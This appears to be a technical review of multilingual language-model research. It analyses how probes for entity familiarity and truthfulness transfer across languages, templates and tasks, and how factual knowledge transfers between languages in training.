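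Such a test would also need a more careful split. If names are unchanged, comparing two lists is enough to make sure that no name appears in both, but if a name has several forms, the researcher must keep all of them in the same group. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying entities from personal recollections, has some of the necessary tools. It assigned every text about an entity to the same part of the data and confirmed that the training, development and test sets shared no entities. It also used alternative names from Wikidata to find texts that gave away the answer, and removed 25 of 25,161. Such alternative names could also link Warszawa with Warsaw and with its spellings in other scripts.

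The results cover one pair of languages, with one template per language, so even Gemma-4's losses on unseen names may come from the stem's particular wording. Brzezinka ran a control with neutral wording, but only within Polish and not for every model.

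## Neutral templates and designs that cross language with wording

Brzezinka ran the control with neutral wording to explain an odd result in the Bielik preprint. Probes that separate well-known from invented names transferred well between athletes, writers and musicians, with an AUROC of at least 0.985, but often did much worse between people and cities. The lowest score was 0.637, for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model.

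The prompts asked "Kim jest" ("who is") about people and "Czym jest" ("what is") about cities, so transferring a probe between them changed both the kind of entity and the question stem. To separate the two effects, Brzezinka asked about the cities and writers again with a stem that is grammatical for both, "Co wiesz o" ("what do you know about"), and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states in all four Bielik models.

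| Bielik model | People to cities and back, original stems (average) | Writers to cities, neutral stem | Cities to writers, neutral stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| 4.5B | 0.92 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| 7B | 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| 11B | 0.87 | 1.000 | 0.816 |

The averages for the original stems cover all six transfers between cities and a group of people. They follow from the average over all transfers and the gap between transfers with and without cities, both of which Brzezinka reports.

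When the wording matches, a probe trained on writers works perfectly on cities. The wording can therefore explain the earlier loss in that direction, but the difference between people and places can't. A probe trained on cities still does much worse on writers in the two biggest models, even with matching wording. Brzezinka suggests, without testing it, that the hidden states of cities lie closer together, so a probe fitted to them generalizes less well. The number of tokens in a name is an unlikely cause, because it separates famous from invented cities only slightly in the two smaller models (AUROC 0.64) and not at all in the two larger ones, where the loss is greatest.

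Neutral wording may have recovered less than half of the total loss in the larger models. With it, their AUROC for transfer between writers and cities, averaged over both directions, is 0.91, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the original stems. This comparison is rough because the earlier averages include athletes and musicians, whom the control left out. The worst original scores, 0.637 and 0.652, came from probes trained on cities and tested on those two groups. How much of these failures is due to wording is unknown. Both scores are also barely above what a useless probe can reach by chance with 84 names.

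### Retraining a probe and carrying it over

In the later preprint, Brzezinka cites this control as evidence that the signal is "robust to a template swap at these scales". The citation is meant to limit how much of the Polish-English result could be due to wording. But the phrase can describe two different tests. After changing the wording, a researcher can either train a new probe on the new hidden states or keep the old probe.

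The control retrained the probes, which separated well-known from invented cities and writers with an AUROC of 0.99 or more, so familiarity is still readable after a neutral question. The cross-language experiment instead applied a probe trained on Polish questions to English ones without changing it. The only Bielik results that move an unchanged probe from one Polish stem to another are those between people and cities, where the AUROC fell in three of the four models. The control is therefore evidence that wording matters for a fixed probe.

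The neutral-stem control also covers only Bielik, not Gemma-4, which lost much more than Bielik when the language changed and the names were new.

A direct test would need no new prompts, because Brzezinka has hidden states for the same 42 well-known and 42 invented writers after both "Kim jest" and "Co wiesz o", and for the same cities after both "Czym jest" and "Co wiesz o". Training a probe on four fifths of the writers under one stem and testing it on the rest under the other would change only the wording. Neither preprint reports this result.

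### Why the change to English cost so little

Bielik lost at most 2 percent of its AUROC on unseen names when the question changed from Polish to English, but sometimes lost a third when the wording changed from "who is" to "what is" within Polish. The tests differ in what else changed, which may explain why switching languages went with a smaller loss even though it seems like the bigger change.

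| Test in Bielik | Kind of entity | Wording | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of people | changes | same | same | AUROC 0.985 to 0.998 |
| People to cities and back, original stems | changes | changes | same | average AUROC 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Writers to cities, neutral stem | changes | same | same | AUROC 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Cities to writers, neutral stem | changes | same | same | AUROC 0.82 to 0.98 |
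| Polish to English, unseen names | same | changes | changes | 98 to 100 percent retained |
| Missing test | same | changes | same | |

One possible explanation is that a new stem hurts a probe's performance only when the kind of entity also changes. Another is that meaning matters more than language. "Kim jest" and "Who is" both ask for a short biography, whereas "Czym jest" asks what kind of thing something is. At the end of the prompt, a model's hidden state probably reflects the kind of answer it is about to give, which translation doesn't change. If this is right, a probe should lose more performance between "Kim jest" and "Co wiesz o" than between "Kim jest" and "Who is". The missing test would check this too.

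A ceiling effect also hides part of the cost. Suppose a probe's scores for known and for invented names follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to $d = 3.3$, and 0.97 to $d = 2.7$. The probe has lost about a fifth of its separation, yet retention is 98 percent. At 0.637, $d$ is only 0.5, so the failure between cities and athletes is severe on either scale.

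A uniform shift in scores can't explain that failure, because it would leave AUROC unchanged. The stem or the kind of entity must change how familiarity appears in the hidden state. The smallest Bielik model complicates this explanation, because its probes lost almost nothing in either test.

### Language, template and interaction

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on Polish "who is" questions and tests it on new names in two languages and two wordings. Let $x$ be 0 for Polish and 1 for English, and let $z$ be 0 for "who is" and 1 for "what do you know about". Any four scores can be written as

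$$S = \mu + \lambda x + \tau z + \iota xz.$$

Here $\mu$ is the score in the original condition, $\lambda$ is the effect of changing only the language, and $\tau$ is the effect of changing only the wording. The interaction $\iota$ is whatever is left when both change:

$$\iota = S_{\text{EN,what}} - S_{\text{EN,who}} - S_{\text{PL,what}} + S_{\text{PL,who}}.$$

In this invented example, the researcher has measured three of the four scores.

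| Language of the question | "Who is" | "What do you know about" |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| English | 0.98 | not measured |

The language effect is −0.01 and the template effect is −0.02. If the interaction is zero, the missing score is 0.96, and English questions score 0.01 lower on average over the two wordings. But the three measured scores are also consistent with a missing score of 0.75. The interaction would then be −0.21, and English questions would score 0.115 lower on average, with "Who is" happening to be an English wording that suits this probe.

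The equation has four unknowns, so three scores can't determine them. A template test in Polish bounds the effect of wording in English only if there is already reason to think that the interaction is small. Brzezinka provides less evidence than the example. The control retrained the probe under the neutral stem, so the Polish score in the right-hand column is missing as well.

### Grids from multilingual prompting

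Such interactions do occur. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) crossed languages with templates for XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 languages. In one task, XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The English template joins the two sentences with "right?" and then "Yes", "No" or "Also", and the most probable word counts as the answer. Native speakers wrote the templates in the other languages. The table gives percent accuracy on 400 examples per language, with no worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 33%.

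| Template | English examples | Chinese examples | Spanish examples | Hindi examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.8 | 48.5 | 37.5 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 33.5 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Hindi | 45.0 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 36.2 |

Nearly all of the apparent gap between English and Chinese comes from the Chinese template, which fails in every language. With the English template, the model gets 50.8 percent of the English examples and 48.5 percent of the Chinese examples right. With the Chinese template, it gets only 33.5 percent of the Chinese examples right, so testing each language only with its own template could suggest that the model can't do the task in Chinese.

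The effect of the Spanish template depends strongly on the language of the examples. Replacing the English template with the Spanish one lowers accuracy on English examples by 11.6 points but raises it on Spanish examples by 8.7, an interaction of 20.3 points. A researcher who tested the Spanish template only on English examples would get the direction of its effect on Spanish examples wrong. With four worked examples in the prompt, the interaction shrinks to 4.5 points, so much of it may come from the model not recognizing the task. Accuracy with the Chinese template stays close to chance even with the worked examples.

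How a template is produced also matters. In Spanish, a native speaker's template and a human translation of the English one both gave about 46 percent, while a machine translation gave 36.5. In Hindi, the machine translation did best, at 41.0 percent against 36.2 for the native speaker's template. No method was best in both languages, so relying on a single template is risky however it was produced.

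The pattern also differs between tasks. On XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, accuracy on Chinese examples was 69 percent with the Chinese template and 63 percent with the English one. On English examples, the English template did better by the same margin. Each language had only 100 examples, so each difference amounts to six questions.

A year later, Fu, Ng and Liu (2022), in *Polyglot Prompting*, trained the 580-million-parameter mT5 on seven multilingual data sets at once. On all seven, English templates gave better average results than templates in the language of the text. The model also did better when the templates for different tasks shared their structure and much of their wording, which resembles what the neutral stem does for people and cities. But the model was trained on these templates, so the results show which wording is easier to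 learn from and provide little evidence about how well it would handle unfamiliar wording.

Average differences can be much smaller in newer models. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports a comparison with mean accuracy of 50.3 percent for English prompts and 51.0 percent for prompts in the task's language, with almost equal variances. These averages do not establish the size of the interaction, however. In XGLM's grid, English templates beat native ones by only 3.5 points on average, because a gain of 15 points in Chinese and a loss of almost 9 in Spanish partly cancelled out.

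### How wording changes labels and confidence

A correctness probe takes its labels from the model's answers, so rewording a question can change its label. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts the two separately. It rewords each benchmark problem in four ways (word choice, the entities named, tone and context, and sentence structure), checks that the correct answer stays the same, and compares the model's answers. If 60 of 1,000 answers changed in each direction, accuracy would stay the same but 12 percent of the probe's labels would change. Familiarity labels do not change with wording because they depend on how famous a name is.

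The probability of an answer can change even if the answer doesn't. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that English labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" around text in another language make the first tokens of the answer less probable. Sequence likelihood averages over all of the answer's tokens, including these, so it would show lower confidence for a reason unrelated to what the model knows. The effect would be largest for short answers, because the first tokens make up more of them.

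The same paper reports that accuracy on an English science test rose by about 8 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, and by about 14 percent for models with 3 and 8 billion, when the correct option was replaced with the paraphrase the model scored highest. It concludes that many errors are mismatches of phrasing. These gains probably overstate the effect of phrasing, because the correct option was chosen from several paraphrases while the wrong options kept their original wording. Even if the paraphrases' scores differed only by random noise, choosing the highest would raise accuracy.

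Few studies vary the prompt wording and measure calibration on the same examples. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does so with 15 small open-weight models, five benchmarks and five versions of each prompt. Conclusions about reliability could change with the definition of calibration, the way the software extracts a stated confidence, and the rule for marking answers. A comparison of languages would need to keep all three fixed.

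P(True) also depends on the wording of the judging question. Its ECE on MGSM is similar across languages (11 percent in English and at most about 17 elsewhere). The figures from Zhou and colleagues make it unlikely that their English judging question explains this similarity, although they attribute it to that question. Under the usual definition of ECE, average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Llama 3 solved 66 percent of the problems in English and 14 percent in Bengali, so its average P(True) must have been at least 54 percent in English and at most 31 percent in Bengali. If the English question had kept confidence about the same across languages, the ECE in Bengali would have been far larger.

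Separating the effects of the question's language, the answer's language and the judging prompt's language requires changing them one at a time. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) treats them as three separate factors.

### Language and culture

The effect of language can also depend on what the question is about. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from everyday questions, such as the age children start preschool. They asked about one country in its own language and in English, and about the United States in both languages, with 500 questions for each combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as follows for English and Chinese.

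| Language of the question | American culture | Chinese culture |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Asking in Chinese instead of English lowers scores by one point on questions about American culture and raises them by six on questions about Chinese culture, an interaction of seven points. Because each comparison uses the same questions in both languages, any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions cancels out. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. For Iran, scores were about one point lower in Persian than in English. GPT-4o translated part of the data, so translation errors may affect some of these figures.

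All the real entities in Brzezinka's experiment are Polish, so it tested both languages in only one column of this table. Testing American athletes and cities would show whether the small drop in performance with English questions is specific to Polish subjects. The drop could be larger or smaller for American subjects, since the benchmark measured answers rather than familiarity.

### Truth probes across tasks

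The same difficulty arises within English in research on truth probes, which are meant to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Researchers want to know whether one probe works for every task, but tasks differ in content and usually also in prompt format.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven data sets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred well between three sets of factual questions but mostly failed between those and biology questions or math problems. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh did not fix the poor transfer. The cosine similarity between probe directions was mostly below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for two of the factual sets.

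Correctness probes can therefore depend heavily on the task. Translating a question doesn't change its task, which may be one reason the probes of Kyriakou and colleagues worked fairly well across languages. Their questions had short factual answers in all six languages, and Azizian and colleagues also found transfer on this kind of task. A probe that transfers from French trivia to Polish trivia might still fail on French math.

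In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) obtained better transfer with more uniform data. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

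The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that data set a true statement counts as a lie, because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them in the wrong order, as expected if it still partly followed literal truth. One sentence of instructions was enough to make a probe fail without any change of language. But the instructions also changed what the labels meant, and a test of templates needs paraphrases that keep the task the same.

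A probe trained on all the data sets together worked on every one, so the sets share a common direction, which probes trained on a single set often missed. Brzezinka's probes trained on cities may have had the same problem. This result is weaker than zero-shot transfer because the training data included every kind of example in the test. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, and their probes did much worse.

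The two studies also measure similarity between probes differently. Azizian and colleagues use the ordinary cosine between weight vectors. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues weight it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A^{\top}\Sigma v_B}{\sqrt{v_A^{\top}\Sigma v_A}\,\sqrt{v_B^{\top}\Sigma v_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. It explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. A high figure is to be expected if probe $B$ is almost perfect on the test data, because any probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of $B$ must then do well too. The measure is still useful because two probes with very different weights can give nearly the same scores when the differences lie in directions along which hidden states hardly vary. Low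 cosines between a Polish and an English probe would therefore not prove that the model uses different signals for the two languages. Comparing the probes' scores on the same English prompts would be more informative.

### A full crossed design

A crossed design for Polish and English could use six templates in each language. Three in each language would form translated pairs, some written first in Polish and some in English. Native speakers would write the other three without seeing the templates in the other language. The translated pairs allow the same question to be compared in both languages, but they can sound unnatural. The independent templates avoid this problem but have no exact counterparts in the other language. Within each language, every template should fit every kind of entity, or the comparison should be limited to one kind.

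This gives twelve conditions. The researcher trains one probe in each and tests it in all twelve, always on names that appear in no training set in any form. Of the 144 combinations, 12 change nothing but the names, 60 change only the wording, and 72 change the language. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \overline{\text{AUROC}}_{\text{same language, new wording}} - \overline{\text{AUROC}}_{\text{new language}}.$$

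If $\Delta$ is close to zero, changing the language lowers the probe's performance no more on average than changing the wording within one language. Six of the 72 combinations pair a template with its own translation. If the probe transfers better in those six than in the other 66, shared meaning matters, as suggested above for "Kim jest" and "Who is". The individual results also matter, because a good average can include templates on which the probe fails.

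The design should also present each name in its original form and, where one exists, its translated form, so that the effect of changing "Warszawa" to "Warsaw" can be separated from the effect of the question around it. With two forms per name, the 504 names in the Bielik data would require at most 12,096 prompts per model. This is feasible for a familiarity probe, which needs one pass through the model per prompt and no generated answer. A correctness probe takes more computation and grading, because the model must answer again in every condition and a judge must mark the new answers.

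Two languages still say little about languages in general. To generalize, the analysis has to treat the languages and templates as samples from a larger population, just as it treats the names. With $L$ target languages, $T$ templates in each and $N$ names, the variance of an average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{lang}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{temp}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{LT} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{name}}^2}{N}.$$

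Using more names reduces only the error that comes from the choice of names. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 between languages, 0.04 between templates and 0.03 for their interaction, and that the choice of names contributes an error of 0.025. With one language and one template, the standard error is 0.063. Using ten times as many names lowers it only to 0.059, but using six languages and eight templates with the original number of names halves it to 0.032.

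*DEPART* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the accuracy of multilingual models on many benchmarks. Differences specific to one model in one language accounted for 7 to 9 percent of the variation in scores, and differences specific to one benchmark in one language accounted for about 4 percent. Language accounted for only about 1.5 percent beyond what the languages' measured features explained. The scores measure accuracy and don't come from probes, but they suggest that a result from one model and one data set may not hold for other models and data sets in the same language.

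Finally, failing to find a difference between languages does not show that there is none. With 42 names per group, a small loss may be noise, but a real loss of 0.04 could also go unnoticed. In an equivalence test, the researcher fixes in advance the largest loss that would not matter, say 0.03, and may claim equivalence only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03. A loss of 0.01 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 is not statistically significant, but it doesn't establish equivalence either, because the interval extends past 0.03. A loss of 0.015 with an interval from 0.005 to 0.025 is statistically significant and still meets the criterion for equivalence.

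The margin should apply to raw AUROC rather than retention. For probes with an AUROC close to 1, a margin on the separation $d$ would be stricter. A study that also claims calibration transfers needs a separate margin for ECE.

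## What changing the training data shows

The tests so far change the question, not the model. They can show whether a signal depends on the language of the question, but not whether it depends on the language of the training text. For example, a model trained on text that mentions a Polish village only in Polish may still treat the village's name as familiar when the question is in English. To find out where a signal comes from, researchers have to compare models trained on different data.

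### Familiarity and popularity

Brzezinka compared twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM are adapted to Polish, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models. For each of the same four domains as before, Brzezinka drew 30 real Polish entities from each of ten popularity bands and added 60 invented ones, making 1,200 real and 240 invented entities in total. Popularity is the number of views of an entity's Polish Wikipedia page over twelve months.

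The probe learned to separate entities in the top three bands from invented ones. Brzezinka then scored every real entity with a probe that had not been trained on it, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the scores followed popularity. The correlation is 1 if a more popular entity always gets a higher score and 0 if there is no relation.

| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation with popularity |
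|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 4, 8, 12 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, 12 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 14 | 0.08, −0.01, 0.11 |

The correlation is between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Polish-adapted models and at most 0.11 in the others. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Bielik model scores three times as high as the largest Qwen3. A second measure, which Brzezinka computed from the activations without training a probe, gives a smaller gap between the two groups (0.18 instead of 0.32) and shows no correlation for the smallest PLLuM model.

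Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may separate real names from invented ones partly by spelling. But spelling probably doesn't explain why the scores rise with popularity, because an obscure footballer's name can look as Polish as a famous footballer's. The correlation with popularity is therefore better evidence of what was in a model's training data than the separation of real from invented names.

Page views are an imperfect measure of how often an entity appears in the training data. Brzezinka counted recent views, but the models were trained on older data. Pages with many views also tend to be longer and have more links. Counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity gave similar results. Neither count shows which language the training text about an entity was in.

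Brzezinka tested the gap between the two groups by reassigning the labels "Polish-adapted" and "other" among the twelve models in all 792 possible ways. The true assignment gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/792, or 0.0013. This test treats the twelve models as independent, but the four Bielik models share training data and methods, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would. If each of the four model families counts as one case, there are only six ways to label two of them as Polish-adapted, and the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6. Brzezinka acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to four than to twelve and puts more weight on the size of the gap.

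### Before and after Polish training

Model families differ in many ways besides the amount of Polish in their training data, so comparing a model with the model it was built from is more informative. The PLLuM team made two of its models by further training openly released general models on Polish text. Brzezinka ran the same test on the original models.

| Before Polish training | Correlation | After Polish training | Correlation |
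|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.102 | PLLuM-12B | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | PLLuM-8B | 0.359 |

The two models in each pair have the same architecture, tokenizer and number of parameters, and the correlation rises by about 0.17 in both pairs. This is the best evidence that Polish training itself strengthens the graded signal. Llama-3.1 scores well above Gemma-4 and Qwen3 without that training, so the starting model matters too.

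Brzezinka attributes the rise to continued pretraining on Polish text alone, which is a slight overstatement. The PLLuM models in the test were also instruction-tuned, which could affect their activations at the end of a prompt. Extra training on Polish also improves both a model's knowledge of Polish people and places and its command of the language.

All the questions in this test were in Polish, so a model might show a weak signal because it reads Polish poorly. The English questions put to Gemma-4 can't rule this out, because that check used the earlier, smaller set of names and did not cover popularity. Asking about the 1,200 graded entities in English, before and after Polish training, would vary the question language and the training language in one experiment.

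A further control would be to train a model on the same Polish text with everything about the tested entities removed. If the correlation still rose, the increase would have to come from the model's better Polish and not from having read about the entities. Nobody has done this for a familiarity signal, but there is a comparable experiment on facts.

### Removing facts from Persian training text

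Oji, Braun and colleagues, in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English and code. They continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English so it would not forget what it had learned. They repeated this with several versions of the Persian text, using a different one each time.

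The test covers 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death, Princeton. For each fact, the researchers put the correct answer and four wrong ones into each of five Persian sentences and counted the answer with the highest average probability as the model's choice. They chose wrong answers that are hard to rule out without knowing the fact. For a capital, these include the country's largest city other than the capital and the capitals of neighboring countries.

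The English-only model, which had no Persian training, got 26.0 percent right, while guessing would get 20 percent. The baseline for the other results should therefore be 26.0 percent. The next table gives each version's accuracy in Persian, first overall and then separately for facts the same model got right and wrong in English.

| Persian training text | All facts (%) | Right in English (%) | Wrong in English (%) |
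|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Removing only the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton isn't enough, probably because a model can connect the two across sentences. Removing every sentence that mentions Einstein lowers accuracy to 32.4 percent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text has no such effect, so the drop comes from the missing facts, not from the smaller amount of Persian.

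The 39.9 percent is the transfer score, the share of facts answered correctly in English that the model also answers correctly in Persian without having read about the subject in Persian. Some of these facts may be easy to guess in any language, so Oji and colleagues also tested the facts the model got wrong in English. It got 24.4 percent of those right in Persian, which is 15.5 points lower. For the English-only model the same difference is 3.4 points, so easier facts explain only a small part of the 15.5 points.

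About 12 points remain that look like real transfer. With 500 facts, the sampling error on this figure is around 11 points in either direction if the groups are treated as independent, so there is probably some transfer, but its size is uncertain. One way to express it is to suppose that the model recalls a share $r$ of the facts and guesses the rest as well as the English-only model does:

$$0.399 = r + (1-r)\times 0.275, \qquad r \approx 0.17.$$

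By this estimate, the model recalls about one in six of the facts it gets right in English, compared with 44 percent with the complete Persian text. Both shares are probably somewhat higher in reality, because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer. The researchers conclude that transfer exists but is limited.

Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transfer at close to the floor. For subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, the transfer score is 51 percent, compared with 82 percent for the model with the complete Persian text. Facts about Persian subjects have a transfer score of 25.0 percent, which fits their low frequency in English, but that score is based on only the 24 facts the model got right in English. Six of them transferred, and the English-only model got seven right.

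In another version of the training data, the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that kept the name but gave none of the tested facts. The model trained on this version had seen the names in Persian many times, but its accuracy was 28.0 percent, lower than when the names were missing altogether. When the test used questions and answers instead of statements, the model that had seen the names was the more accurate of the two, so the drop may depend on the template. In both formats, it was much less accurate than the model trained on the complete text.

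These results come from one small model design and one language with its own script. Larger models might share more across languages, and more might transfer from English to a language written in the Latin alphabet.

### What a fact read in another language is worth

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from the beginning and controlled exactly how often each fact appeared. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted texts about them 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a line to the results,

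$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often the model read a fact in languages $A$ and $B$, and $\text{acc}_A$ is its accuracy on questions in $A$. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of reading a fact in the other language, relative to reading it in the language of the question.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million parameters. For English and Russian it was 1.9 percent, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9 percent. Treating accuracy as a straight-line function of exposures is a simplification, because accuracy rises more slowly as exposures accumulate, but the ratios are so low that this makes little difference.

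A ratio near 1 percent can explain the pattern in the Persian results. The typical world-famous subject appears 196,000 times in the English text, which would be worth roughly 2,000 mentions in Persian. The typical Persian subject appears there 284 times, which would be worth about three. This comparison is rough because a mention of someone doesn't always state the fact in question, and the languages and models differ.

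Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English. The second copy replaced every token with a duplicate that had its own ID. The two "languages" were otherwise identical, yet training on a fact in one gave no measurable benefit in the other (the ratio was −2.6 percent, which is zero within the noise). When they forced each token and its duplicate to share half of their embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, the ratio rose to 82.7 percent.

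Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent facts from transferring, but other differences between real languages also limit transfer. Translating the Arabic text word by word into English tokens raised the ratio from 0.9 percent to at most 12.6 percent.

### Facts recorded in only one language

Researchers can't retrain large commercial models, but they can choose questions whose answers probably appeared in the training data in only one language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages, then translated the questions into the other eleven. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which is well known in Germany but hardly discussed elsewhere.

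They report two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, but counts only questions the model got right in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models they tested, scored 41.6 percent overall and 65.0 percent on transfer. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 2.8 percent overall and 23.5 percent on transfer.

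Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives accuracy in the source language, which is about 64 percent for Gemini and 12 percent for Qwen. The small model's main problem is that it rarely has the fact in any language. The transfer scores can't be compared with the 39.9 percent for Persian, because a model that has learned nothing about the subject still gets about a quarter of those answers right by choosing among five options.

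Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between Indonesian and these languages about as well as they did among the European languages. Extreme scores for single language pairs are less reliable. For example, the perfect score from German to Indonesian is based on at most 16 questions.

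The failures come mostly from recall, since the models can work across languages when the prompt contains the fact. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall score rose from 34.5 to 94.3 percent when it was given the article's opening in the original language. Naming the source language raised the score only to 41.4 percent, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4 percent.

Goldman and colleagues assume that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the model has read little about that subject in that language. They cannot verify this for models whose training data are secret. If a model did read about the subject in that language outside Wikipedia, some of what they count as transfer is ordinary recall, and the true transfer score is lower than the measured one.

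### Recovering facts through other languages

A model that answers a question wrongly in Japanese may still be able to retrieve the fact. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. They used ECLeKTic and a second benchmark, CLIKE, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in all the tested languages. The instructions were always in the language of the original question.

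| How the model answers | ECLeKTic accuracy (%) | CLIKE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| After reasoning in the question's language | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language, combined | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Through English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Through a language it chooses after considering where the fact comes from | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Thirteen such attempts, combined | 59.3 | 75.0 |

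One Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied. Through English, the model named the University of Buenos Aires, a natural guess, but through Spanish it correctly named the National University of La Plata.

More than half of the gain on ECLeKTic, from 38.4 to 59.3 percent, may come from repeated attempts rather than from changing the language, because thirteen attempts in the question's own language reach 50.6 percent. CLIKE gives clearer evidence that the language matters, because a single attempt through a self-chosen language scores nine points higher than thirteen attempts in the question's own language.

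At least one of the thirteen attempts through self-chosen languages was right for 81.7 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, compared with 71.6 percent for thirteen attempts in the question's language. Diskind and colleagues treat the 81.7 percent as an estimate of how much knowledge the search makes accessible, but warn that it may be too high because, with so many attempts, some will be right by luck. A user can't tell which attempt is right, so neither figure shows how well the method works in practice.

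### Whether answers only vary more

The success of repeated attempts fits a rival explanation of the gap between languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), Piratla, Jain and colleagues propose that models often have the same best answer in both languages but give it less consistently in the weaker one. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was established, it reliably gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi, while its answers in other languages varied by many years but centered on 1992.

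In their model, the probabilities of the answers are a softmax of scores $z$ multiplied by a number $\alpha$, much as in temperature scaling. If changing the language only lowers $\alpha$, the answers vary more but the most likely one stays the same, so taking the most common of many answers would close the gap. If changing the language alters $z$ so that a different answer becomes the most likely, taking the most common answer makes the two languages disagree more consistently.

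Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. As they combined more answers, the results in the two languages became more similar. They estimate that about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions have the same underlying answer in both languages.

This estimate is probably too high. It counts a question as matching when numerical representations of the average answers in the two languages are about as similar as those of two correct answers usually are. Two wrong years or two similar names can pass this test. Zero-temperature sampling, which removes nearly all the variation, also sometimes produced a consistently wrong answer. In this setting, Gemini always said that Lake Fucino was declared drained in 1870, but the correct year is 1878.

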